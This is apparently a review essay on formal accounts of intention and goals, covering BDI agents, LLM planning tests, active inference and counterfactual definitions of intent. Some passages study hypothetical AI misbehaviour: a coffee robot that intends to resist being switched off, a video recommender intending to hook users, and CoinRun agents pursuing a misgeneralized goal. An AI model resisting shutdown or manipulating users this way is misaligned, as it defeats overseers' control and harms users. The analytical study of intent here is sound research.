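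Even the consistency check was hard to get right. Suppose an agent has enough money to attend either a workshop or the conference after it, but not both. An earlier formal version of Shoham's idea required only that there be some course of events in which the requirements for each action hold. A plan to attend both passes this check, because an agent that skips the workshop had enough money for it at the time and still has enough for the conference afterwards. Van Zee and Doder's version instead requires that the agent be able to carry out the whole sequence.

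This version can still give odd results. In an example from van Zee and colleagues, Bobby intends to buy food and later cleaning equipment, but he doesn't have enough money for both. His intentions are still consistent because he could rob a bank between the two trips. If there is no other way to get the money, the database may imply that he will rob the bank, even if he would much rather not.

The database handles the dentist case well, storing the filling as an intention and the pain only as a weak belief about the filling's results. But this works because an entry contains so little. The pair (buy food, 2 pm) doesn't record what the food is for. It records an intention to do something later, not the intention with which the agent acts, and van Zee and Doder admit that their notion of intention leaves out important features. Such entries are still enough for a calendar, and Shoham and two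 colleagues used the idea in Timeful, a scheduling app that Google bought in 2015.

### Commitments in AI agents

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) includes some of what the database leaves out. The paper is about personal assistants that run all day and have to decide for themselves when to act. It defines an intention as five things: the outcome to bring about or maintain, a priority, a condition for keeping the intention, a condition for ending it, and the kinds of behaviour that may serve it.

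Most of these intentions are usually dormant. The assistant repeatedly works out how strongly the situation calls for each one. Of those that pass a threshold, one becomes active, chosen partly by priority. Suppose the assistant has a standing commitment to protect its user's obligations. When it hears the user promise a colleague a report by Friday, that commitment becomes active. The assistant sees that Friday is already full, sets aside time earlier in the week, and drafts an outline, but it leaves the sending to the user because its rules forbid sending messages without confirmation.

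This fills a gap, since Cohen and Levesque said little about when a stored intention should lead to action. But they gave general rules for dropping an intention, whereas Ferreira leaves the conditions open for each one. The format therefore allows an intention that ends "when something more interesting comes up", which Bratman would hardly have called a commitment. Ferreira also lets programmers decide how to calculate the activation levels, and reports no experiments.

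Developers often describe agents built on large language models (LLMs) as planning and monitoring their own actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) checked such claims against behaviour. The researchers gave agents 50 tasks in plain English, such as stacking blocks or moving hospital patients between wards. A formal model of each task, hidden from the agent, determined whether each action was possible, whether the agent had reached the goal and whether any plan could reach it. Ten of the tasks had no solution. The researchers ran 1,800 episodes with four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four are now old, and none had the long-reasoning training that newer models get.

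The best set-up solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when the models had to write out a complete plan, while the best step-by-step set-up solved only 40%. The environment can't explain the drop, because an agent acting step by step could always have written a full plan first and then followed it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time without a complete plan, though the experiment didn't test this directly. If they're right, the agents lacked the kind of settled plan that Bratman thought limited agents need.

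The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare this with Cohen and Levesque's rule that a rational agent drops an intention once it believes the goal is unachievable, and say that the agents almost never did so. But an agent that keeps trying because it hasn't noticed that a task is impossible is still following the rule. The experiment therefore shows a problem with the agents' beliefs and tells us little about their commitment. Any attempt at an impossible action also ended the episode, so the experiment couldn't show what the agent would have done next. Such attempts accounted for about nine in ten failures on unsolvable tasks when agents acted step by step. To test commitment, researchers would have to show an agent that its goal had become impossible, check that it believed this, and see whether it kept trying.

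### Testing a component labelled "purpose"

Some designers name a part of their system after the property they want the system to have. Guo and Duan (2026), in *DIKWP+BUG Architecture for Purpose-Aware Cognitive Computing*, organise a system into data, information, knowledge, wisdom and purpose. In simulations, their prototype raised the accuracy of medical triage from 85% to 92% and drove without collisions, while the comparison system crashed in about two out of ten runs. These results are for the whole system and would be the same if the purpose component had a different name. Guo and Duan leave it to future work to test the system with parts removed and the amount of computing kept equal.

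Even that test wouldn't justify the label. If triage got worse without the purpose component, that would show the component was useful, but it might only have been storing past cases. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers were giving their data structures names like "GOAL" and then reading too much into them.

A better test is to change what the component contains and leave everything else alone. Suppose a triage system's component contains the aim of treating the most urgent patients first, and someone replaces it with the aim of keeping waiting times equal. The system's decisions should then serve the new aim, even in situations nobody prepared it for. If the usual way of shortening a queue isn't available, the system should look for another. A thermostat's dial passes the first part of this test, since turning it changes the room's temperature. It fails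 the second part, because a thermostat with a broken heater doesn't look for another source of heat.

The test also has to rule out that the component is a belief. Changing a delivery drone's map sends it somewhere else, just as changing its goal does. Contrary evidence distinguishes the two. If the drone's camera shows that a street isn't where the map puts it, the drone should correct its map but keep its goal of delivering the pizza.

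To count as a commitment in Bratman's sense, the component should also keep the system from adopting conflicting plans, and its contents should change once the system learns that it has succeeded. Researchers could run all these checks quickly on a BDI program because they know where it stores its intentions. With a neural network, they would first have to find out whether it stores intentions in any particular place.

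## The goal as a set point or a preferred prediction

A thermostat has a setting, a thermometer and a way of bringing the temperature to the setting, but it stores no plans. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that purpose needs little more than this. The paper, written by a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer, helped to start cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

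"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" starts its account of purpose with voluntary action. Someone who reaches for a glass of water chooses to drink, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. Negative feedback guides the movement by measuring how far the hand still is from the glass and correcting the error. A torpedo that homes in on a ship works the same way, so it has a purpose of its own. A clock doesn't, even though people built it for one, because its movement isn't directed toward any final condition.

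The theory also explains how purposeful action can fail. A machine chasing a moving light may overshoot, then correct so strongly that it overshoots further in the other direction, swinging ever more widely until it misses the light. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, show a very similar pattern when they lift a glass of water. Their hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

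### Pursuing what isn't there

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined a goal as a final condition in which the agent reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They also thought that signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some point. Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that one can pursue something that doesn't exist. A mouse can search a cupboard for cheese that someone threw away last week. The search has a purpose, but there is no cheese to send signals or stand in any relation to the mouse.

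The usual explanation of how a goal can guide behavior before it is reached is that the set point is inside the agent. In the control systems Powers describes in *Living Control Systems* (1989), a comparator computes the difference between what the system senses and an internal reference signal. A thermostat set to 30 °C keeps the heater running even in a room that the heater can't warm above 22 °C. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) makes a similar point about people looking for their car keys. Past experience guides the search, so nothing in the future has to act on the present.

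This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up the method of Rosenblueth and colleagues, who wanted to study only what goes into an object and what comes out, leaving its internal structure aside. If the goal is an internal setting, an observer has to look inside the object or infer the goal.

Feedback is also very common. *The Purpose of Purpose*, an online essay, equates purpose with feedback that optimises for a target, and finds it even in the fundamental physics that keeps the universe from flying apart. That definition hardly excludes anything. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, reserve goals in the full sense for systems that model what their actions would lead to. Such systems, which include people but not the weather, can aim at a future state that never comes about.

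### Goals as preferred observations

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, replaces the single set point with a probability distribution g over observations. The more probability g gives to an observation, the more the agent prefers it. The "surprise" of an observation x is defined as −ln g(x), though the agent needn't feel surprised. In an example from Levine, a creature's distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37 °C. Cold therefore has high surprise for the creature, so it puts on a coat.

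A hungry mouse gives a high preferred probability to eating, so an hour in the dark without food is very surprising relative to its preferences. This is a reply to critics who have asked why a creature that avoids surprise wouldn't just sit in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens. The creature would sit there if its goal were the same as its prediction of what it will observe.

Treating a goal as a preferred prediction works only if the theory distinguishes goals from ordinary predictions. In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) state that Bayesian inference contains no notion of a goal, and they add a separate "desire distribution" to supply one. The modeller therefore still has to label something as the goal, as in a causal influence model.

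To choose what to do, the agent gives each option a score called its expected free energy, and favours options with low scores:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the observations that the agent predicts, with probabilities Q(x), are from the ones it prefers. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions match and positive otherwise:

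risk = Σ Q(x) × ln[Q(x) / g(x)]

Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the observation even if the agent knew the true state of the world. For example, a mouse in a dark cupboard may or may not notice cheese that is right in front of it. An agent that minimises ambiguity therefore favours places where it can see clearly. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

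Some versions include another term. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) subtracts "novelty", which is how much the agent expects to learn about how the world works. It also points out that the standard formula scores fixed sequences of actions, so it doesn't represent how an agent would change course after seeing something new.

### Why the mouse turns down certain cheese

Suppose the mouse always sees clearly whether it has got the cheese, so ambiguity is zero. Its goal distribution gives cheese a probability of 0.9 and no cheese a probability of 0.1. A policy that gets the cheese 80% of the time has a risk of

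0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

Risk is also the expected surprise minus the entropy of the outcome, where entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is. Splitting it up in this way shows where the ranking comes from:

| Chance of cheese | Expected surprise | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| 50% | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

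The mouse ranks an 80% chance of cheese above certain cheese, and a 90% chance above both. A utility maximiser that likes cheese would take the certain cheese. The mouse would too if it minimised only expected surprise, but its objective also rewards keeping the outcome uncertain.

Levine's survey shows how close the two approaches are otherwise. In both, the agent has a model of how the world works, updates its beliefs from what it observes and then chooses a policy. The goal is a utility function in one and a distribution in the other, and a simple formula translates between them:

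utility of a history = the sum of ln g(x) over its observations

With this translation, minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. Any bounded utility function on single observations can take this form, up to a constant. But the translation covers only utilities that add up over time, so it can't express the task of always turning the same way in a maze unless the observations include a record of past turns.

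Expected free energy also equals expected surprise minus the information that the agent expects its observations to give it about the state of the world. A utility maximiser lacks this second term, so it will stop to sniff for cheese only if the smell might change what it does, whereas an active-inference agent values the information for its own sake. Valuing information this way is a substitute for working out in advance what each piece will be good for, and it takes less computation. In the example, though, the mouse sees everything, so the information it gains is just the entropy of the outcome, and the term that makes it curious also makes it turn down guaranteed cheese.

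The two approaches also differ in what counts as the same goal. Doubling every utility makes no difference to a utility maximiser, but doubling ln g changes the mouse's preferred odds of cheese from 9:1 to 81:1, and the mouse then ranks certain cheese above an 80% chance. The distribution therefore fixes both how the agent ranks outcomes and how much it will give up to keep the outcome uncertain.

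Kuhn (2025) gives counterexamples to the claim that active inference includes expected utility theory as a special case. He finds that an active-inference agent in a Markov decision process is equivalent to a utility maximiser with limits on how it processes information, but that the two differ slightly when the process is only partially observable.

### How defenders respond

One response is to give a mouse that always wants cheese a sharper goal. If its preferred probability of cheese is 0.99, certain cheese has a risk of 0.010 and an 80% chance has a risk of 0.429. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove that as preferences become infinitely sharp, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties between sequences with equal expected reward. For tasks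 longer than one step, the standard way of choosing actions can still miss the best policy, but a version that plans backwards from the end finds it.

This shows that active inference can imitate a reward maximiser but leaves open how sharp a real agent's goal is. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say that how to specify the preferred distribution has received hardly any attention.

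Another response is that people do like to keep their options open. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 20 hungry people chose between lotteries for snacks. Every snack in a lottery had the same chance of being won, and the researchers left out snacks that a participant strongly liked or disliked. In the trials where surprise minimisation and value maximisation made clearly different predictions, 75% of choices fitted surprise minimisation, which favours the lottery with more kinds of snack. In a second experiment, 19 people showed the same preference for variety when the prizes were coloured squares.

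This is decent evidence that uncertainty can decide a choice between options of nearly equal value. The key trials offered lotteries of similar value, so they don't show whether people would give up something they want for the sake of uncertainty.

When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about a tenth of the time, so they win less often than if they always chose the better one. Millidge and colleagues argue that this "probability matching" isn't purely irrational, because it follows from matching a preferred distribution and the extra exploration may help when the world keeps changing. But whether it follows depends on what the distribution describes. If people prefer to win with probability 0.9, always choosing the better option matches that exactly, and they have no reason to try the other one.

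Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues present the aversion to risk as a merit. The formula heavily penalises any policy that could lead to an outcome to which the goal assigns almost no probability, which would be useful in robot-assisted surgery. This protects only against such outcomes. The mouse's goal assigns going hungry a probability of 0.1, so the formula only slightly penalises a policy that leaves the mouse hungry one time in five.

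### Adding an intended state

In 2022, researchers reported that brain cells in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong, and called the behaviour sentient, which many people disputed. In response, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) defined three kinds of behaviour in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*. Reactive behaviour, like a thermostat's, involves no prediction of an action's consequences. Sentient behaviour involves such a prediction, and the word in this narrow sense implies nothing about feelings. Intentional behaviour also aims at a particular future state.

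An agent with an intended state first marks every state from which it could get there in one move. It then marks every state that leads to one of those, and keeps working backwards until it has marked its current state. This shows which moves lead to dead ends, and the agent adds a penalty to the expected free energy of those moves.

Friston and colleagues first simulated the cells in the dish. The simulated player got no reward, but received random noise whenever it missed the ball. It learned that missing led to ambiguous observations and began to avoid them. In a small box, it started hitting the ball after about 150 of 512 time steps, with rallies of up to seven hits. In a wider, lower box, its rallies never exceeded four hits. When the researchers made hitting the ball an intended state, the player had rallies of four to six hits after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently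 after three minutes.

They then gave two agents 100 puzzles based on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player rearranges four balls on three towers. Both agents knew the possible moves. One preferred observations that looked like the target arrangement, and it failed every puzzle that took five moves or more. The other had the target as its intended state and solved all 100.

That is a big difference, but the second agent could also work backwards through as many as 64 moves, while the first looked only one move ahead. The experiment shows that planning backwards helps, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent's goal has to be an intended state. A reward for reaching the target should work just as well with the same backward search. Friston and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning can't explain intentional behaviour therefore seems too strong.

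Their distinction between states and observations is still useful. A good fake would satisfy a mouse that only wants to see and smell cheese, but not one whose intended state is having cheese, if that mouse could tell the difference. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) uses the same distinction.

A maze simulation also separates the agent's destination from what it prefers to avoid on the way. The agent had the same intended state in both cases, but it cut across a black square when its preference for white squares was mild and took a longer route of about 20 steps when the preference was strong.

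Friston and colleagues accept that the definition implies a baby can't act intentionally, because intentional behaviour requires a precise model of the hidden states of the world. A baby reaching for a rattle looks like a counterexample.

### Goals as models of the world

The AI researcher Richard Ngo extends the idea in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), proposing that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. One advantage is that the distance between a belief and a goal is meaningful, so the agent can act to reduce it, as a rocket does when it corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

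Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they can score almost any outcome but usually depend on only a few simple features. He calls goal-models "local but deep". An architect's idea of a great cathedral covers how all the parts fit together, but she may be unable to say how far a given building falls short of it, or which of two gambles between flawed cathedrals she would take. Being unable to compare the gambles would violate the completeness condition of the utility theorem. Ngo thinks the gambles are the wrong thing to ask about. But if the money runs out, she will have to choose between flawed cathedrals, and her ideal may not be enough to decide which is better.

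Ngo also acknowledges that his account works best close to the goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course with constant small corrections, but a schoolchild who wants to become a chief executive has to compare whole careers first. He suggests that people make such choices by trying to preserve their idea of who they are, which would make these choices a kind of feedback control too.

Ngo admits that he doesn't know what a world model is. Active inference treats it as something that generates predictions of observations. He compares this to defining a parliament as something that generates laws, which is true but leaves out the arguing and bargaining. He suspects that a world model consists of many partial models that have to reach agreement, but he doesn't know how they do it. Until someone works that out, defining goals as models of the same type does little to clarify what goals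 are.

A reader of the post offered a working example of a goal without a utility function. A program learns to predict how people play a video game, and is then used to predict what a player who goes on to win would do next. It plays reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win, because its predictions don't distinguish actions that cause winning from those that merely accompany it. If successful mice happened to twitch their whiskers before finding cheese, a mouse built this way might twitch its whiskers and wait for the cheese to appear.

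## The intention as a counterfactual reason for a choice

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys his neighbour Alice's car, as he knew it would. If the insurer had been going to pay him anyway, he would have left the garage alone, so he burned it for the money. If Alice's car had been going to burn anyway, he would still have started the fire, so he didn't do it to destroy the car.

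Ward and colleagues, who came up with this example, turn the test into a definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some alternative would have been just as good for the agent, had the alternative also been certain to cause that outcome. The definition also works for the dental patient who expects her filling to hurt. Staying at home wouldn't become as good as going to the dentist if it were certain to hurt too, so she doesn't intend the pain, whether or not she ever hears about a new anaesthetic.

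To put numbers on Bob's choice, let the insurance money be worth 10 to him, the garage 4 and Alice's car nothing:

- burning the garage: 10 − 4 = 6
- not burning it: 0
- not burning it, but getting the money anyway: 10
- not burning it, but Alice's car burns anyway: 0

If he would get the money anyway, not burning the garage would be at least as good for him as burning it, so he intends to get the money. He doesn't intend to lose the car, because burning the garage would still be better for him even if the car would be lost anyway.

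Cano Córdoba uses a simpler definition that doesn't require utilities. An agent intends to reach a set of states if, from any starting point, its policy reaches them with the highest possible probability. But if the fire is certain to bring both the money and the loss of the car, both outcomes meet this condition, so the definition doesn't distinguish Bob's aim from the side effect.

### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions

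Max Kleiman-Weiner and several colleagues proposed a counterfactual test of this kind in 2015. Ward and colleagues build on the version in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the agent a utility function and a set of causal models, each with a probability because the agent may be unsure how the world works, and then define three things.

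The first is intending an action. Bob intends to start the fire if he starts it, has at least one other option, and expects no other option to be better. The second condition excludes an epileptic's seizure. The third seems too strict, since a smoker who lights up believing it would be better not to still smokes intentionally.

The second is intending to affect a variable, such as whether Alice still has a car. Testing one variable at a time can miss this kind of intention. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car is worth 5 to him, so burning the garage is now worth 11. If he didn't burn it, he would get 10 from the money alone or 5 from the loss of the car alone. Both are less than 11, so neither variable explains his choice by itself, but together they would give him 15. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of variables that, once fixed at the values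 the action would give them, makes some alternative at least as good as the action. The agent intends to affect every variable in such a set. If the loss of the car is worth only 3 to Bob, burning the garage is worth 9 and the money alone still gives him 10, so the car isn't in the set and he doesn't intend its loss, although he is glad of it.

The third is intending to bring about a particular outcome. The agent must intend to affect the variable and believe that the outcome is possible, and no other outcome the agent considers possible can be better for it. For example, a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung as the only hope of curing a cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but the outcome she intended was survival.

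The results depend on which alternatives count. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic at 1 and can fund one of two programmes, each with an overhead of 1:

- programme 1, with 5 schools and 4 clinics: 5 + 4 − 1 = 8
- programme 2, with 2 schools and 5 clinics: 2 + 5 − 1 = 6

Daniel chooses programme 1, surely for the sake of both the schools and the clinics. But if programme 2 also came with 5 schools, it would be worth 9, so fixing the schools is enough and he doesn't count as intending the clinics. If the only alternative is to do nothing, fixing the schools gives him 5 and fixing the clinics gives him 4. Only fixing both gives him more than 8, so he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare an action only with a "reference set" of alternatives, which might contain doing nothing, what people expected of the agent, or what society considers the moral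 choice.

Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on the choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the man's death, the person intended the hit but not the death. If it has a single variable for both, the person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions depend on the model, and suggest using a single variable when the agent can't imagine the man surviving. That rule is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on how the agent thinks about the situation, which the causal facts don't determine.

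### What the recommender intends

Ward and colleagues illustrate their definition with a program that recommends videos. Half of its users like comedy and half like drama. Users watch any video that suits their taste or is addictive. The program earns 1 if the user watches the video and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Comedy lovers | Drama lovers | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
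| Match the user's taste | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy, but drama lovers watch anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the program always shows addictive videos, and the only alternative in the reference set is "always comedy". If drama lovers would watch whatever it showed, "always comedy" would be just as good, so the program intends drama lovers to watch. It doesn't intend comedy lovers to watch, because they would also watch under "always comedy".

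This result requires fixing an outcome for some users and not for others, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions don't allow. Ward and colleagues call everything that chance decides the "setting", which in this example is just the user's taste. Their full definition starts from the policy π that the agent follows. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if it meets three conditions:

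1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and each variable in Y has a list of settings. The list for O includes e.
2. For some policy π′ in the reference set, the expected utility of π is no higher than the expected utility of π′ would be if each variable in Y took, in its listed settings, the value that π would give it.
3. Removing any variable or setting would break the second condition.

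For the recommender, Y contains only whether the user watches, and the list contains only "likes drama". Adding "likes comedy" would leave the expected utility at 1, so the third condition excludes it.

Ward and colleagues introduced the settings to repair two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's third definition. Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, which earns the program 3. What the program shows affects whether users watch but not who falls asleep, and a sleeping user is the best outcome it considers possible. Under the older definition, the program therefore intends users to fall asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend them to watch while awake, even though it chose its policy for that reason. Under the newer definition, fixing what happens with a sleeping user changes nothing, so the third condition removes that setting.

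Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, and they remark that "hopes" would be a better word.

Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Roughly, this means the outcome would not have happened without the decision, possibly with some other facts held as they were. The proof relies on the third condition. If the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in some setting, fixing the outcome there would make no difference, so that setting wouldn't be on the list.

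It follows that an agent can't intentionally cause what it believes will happen anyway, which isn't always plausible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a story by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which Jones poisons Smith. A man called Black also wants Smith dead, and would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones hadn't used the poison. Jones doesn't know this, so he intends Smith's death. But if he had known, and had been certain that Smith would die whatever he did, then under Ward and colleagues' definition he could have poisoned Smith without intentionally causing his death, which few courts would accept. The best reply is probably that Jones must have had some reason to use the poison, such as wanting to be the one who killed Smith, and that the model needs a variable for that reason. But then the modeller has to know the reason before building the model.

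### When another policy is just as good

The recommender could have matched each user's taste, which also earns 1. If that policy is in the reference set, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the wrong result. It compares the chosen policy with the best alternative, which here is just as good without fixing any variables. The smallest set of variables that must be fixed is therefore empty, and the definition implies that the program intends nothing, even though it shows everyone addictive videos to make them watch.

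Ward and colleagues' definition only needs one policy in the reference set to pass. If we apply the third condition to that same policy, as seems natural, "always comedy" still shows that the program intends drama lovers to watch. This fits how people explain their choices. A commuter with two equally good roads to work has no reason to take the coast road rather than the other one, but she does have a reason to take it rather than stay at home.

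The drawback is that any sufficiently bad alternative can create an intention. In a discussion of praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a man who does nothing although he could have shot Tom. If shooting Tom is in the reference set and the man would hate Tom to die, then he intentionally causes Tom to live by sitting in his chair. The reference set also determines which viewers the recommender intends to reach. If "always drama" replaces "always comedy" in the set, the recommender intends comedy lovers to watch instead.

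Under the definition, a program that matches users' tastes and one that shows them addictive videos both intend drama lovers to watch. To represent what is wrong with the second program, the model needs another variable for whether the user is hooked. A hooked drama lover would watch even under "always comedy", so with that variable, the second program also intends drama lovers to get hooked.

### What lawyers need from a definition

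Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) draws on the law to work out what a definition of intent for algorithms should satisfy. Ward and colleagues list seven of his requirements:

- An agent can only intend results that it foresees, which excludes freak accidents.
- The result needn't be likely, or people could attempt long-shot crimes with impunity.
- Judgements about causes and foreseeability are subjective.
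- Intent doesn't depend on success.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means.
- An agent can indirectly intend a side effect that it doesn't want.
- An agent can only intend the result of a future action if it has committed itself to acting.

Ward and colleagues say their definition meets all of these except the one about side effects, which they deliberately leave out. Three of their claims need some qualification.

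The one about success holds only in a sense. If a bomber's device fails to go off, he hasn't intentionally caused a death in that setting, because nobody died. Under the definition, he still chose his policy in order to cause deaths in the settings where the bomb works, and a court would need to ask about those settings too.

The claim about means and ends holds in Ward and colleagues' example. A robot has to fetch coffee, which involves getting beans, running the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off first. The robot could skip any of these steps that were going to happen anyway, so it intends all of them. But the definition can also include the means and leave out the end. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades and a job at 10 each, and studying at −1. Studying gets her good grades, which lead to the job, so it is worth 19 in total.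 If she were guaranteed only the job, not studying would be worth 10, so she would still study. If she were guaranteed the grades, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. The smallest set of outcomes that would remove her reason to study therefore contains only the grades, and she doesn't count as intending to get the job.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her and assigning the first 10 to that variable. Not studying is then as good as studying only if she gets both the accomplishment and the job anyway, so she intends both. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same condition about smallest sets, so it has the same problem and needs the same repair.

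Commitment is the weakest of the three. Ward and colleagues say that an agent commits itself to its future decisions when it chooses a policy. This is much weaker than what Bratman meant by commitment, because nothing in the model keeps the agent to that policy later or stops it from comparing all its options again.

Side effects matter because the law often punishes people for them. The standard example is a man who plants a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He wouldn't plant it if the plane were going to be destroyed anyway, but he would if the passengers were going to die anyway. In a separate paper, Ashton (2021) shows that under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions, and under the 2015 version of the test, the man doesn't directly intend to kill anyone. Ashton adds a definition of oblique intent, which covers side effects of what an agent directly intends. A separate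 definition seems better than a broader version of the original, because the bomber and someone who wants the passengers dead would act differently if they had the chance to destroy an empty plane.

Halpern returned to the subject with Meir Friedenberg in *Intents in Actions* (2025), a paper for a conference on AI and law. Compagno and Zennaro cite it on the need to consider what an agent knows and believes, but they argue that adding decision and utility variables to a causal model puts the agent in the wrong place.

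### Instrumental goals in a causal model

For the coffee robot, staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning one it pursues as a means to another. Researchers in AI safety worry about instrumental goals because agents with very different final goals could share the same one. Tom Everitt, a co-author of Ward and colleagues' paper, and several others had earlier defined an "instrumental control incentive". An agent has this incentive if controlling a variable, separately from everything else its decision affects, would change how well it does.

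An incentive depends on what would be useful to an agent that acts optimally, while an intention depends on why the agent chose its actual policy. Even so, Ward and colleagues prove that the two have the same requirements in a causal diagram. An agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. In Bob's case, one chain runs from the fire through the insurance money to his utility, but none runs through Alice's car to his utility. Designers can therefore rule out some intentions from the diagram alone. They can't use it to prove that an intention is present, because a chain guarantees only that some set of equations for the diagram would give the agent that intention.

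*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the definition to exclude accidental misleading from deception. But it assesses intent "at the design level", by whether causing an outcome is the reason for an algorithm's architecture. This test differs from the definition because a program can pick up aims in training that nobody designed, and its designers' reasons would not reveal them.

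### From the agent's model to its behaviour

The causal model so far represents what the agent believes, which works for Bob but is hard to apply to a program that learned by trial and error and never built a model of the world. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a legal definition of intention to such programs. Under this definition, an agent acts intending a result if it wants the result, believes the action might bring it about and acts because of that belief. Training makes a program more likely to repeat whatever led to the result, so perhaps the program meets the last two conditions. But the paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far.

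Ward and colleagues avoid the problem with a second definition that refers only to behaviour. It draws on Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents*, which defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If the ice is so slippery that a mouse slides to the side opposite the one it heads for three times out of four, a mouse that has had time to learn goes left to end up on the right, whereas a ball rolling down a slope doesn't adjust in this way.

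Kenton and colleagues also use this idea to work out which variables are decisions and which are utilities, so the modeller doesn't have to decide. The mouse's choice is a decision because its rule for choosing changes when someone alters the ice or moves the cheese. A utility is a variable that still affects the rule after all the variable's further effects are cut off. Getting the cheese passes this test. The mouse's position doesn't, because the mouse stops caring where it is once its position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese. Cold paws also fail if the mouse keeps choosing the same way when someone warms the floor without making it less slippery. This is a good answer to the worry that someone could just as well mark the cold paws as the utility, provided that an experimenter can make all these changes and the mouse has time to adapt.

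Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would lead it to change its policy. As before, the test must fix no more variables or settings than necessary. An observer needs a causal model of the agent's surroundings, but doesn't need to know the agent's utility function.

Ward and colleagues prove that their two definitions always agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses a policy with the highest possible expected utility no matter what anyone changes in its environment. It must also have a fallback policy that it abandons only for a strictly better one.

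The proof uses the fact that fixing outcomes at the values the current policy would produce doesn't change how good that policy is. If an optimal agent then switches to another policy, the new policy must be at least as good as the current one, which is what the first definition requires. Conversely, if fixing the outcomes makes the fallback policy as good as the current one, the agent has no reason to avoid the fallback policy and returns to it.

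The fallback policy condition matters for the recommender. If its fallback is to match users' tastes, it will never show addictive videos to everyone, because that earns no more than matching tastes does. If its fallback is "always comedy", it may choose addictive videos, and it will return to comedy once drama lovers are going to watch anyway.

Real agents meet neither condition exactly. They also have to know what has changed. If the insurer is going to pay Bob anyway but nobody tells him, he will still burn his garage, and an observer would wrongly conclude that he didn't do it for the money.

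### Testing game players and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural definition to experiments that others had run with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. By default, the player starts at the left end of the level and the coin is at the right end. Programs trained on these levels learned to run to the right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of such a program, it still ran to the end of the level, so under the definition it had not intended to get the coin. A program trained with the coin in many different places no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it, so it had intended to get the coin.

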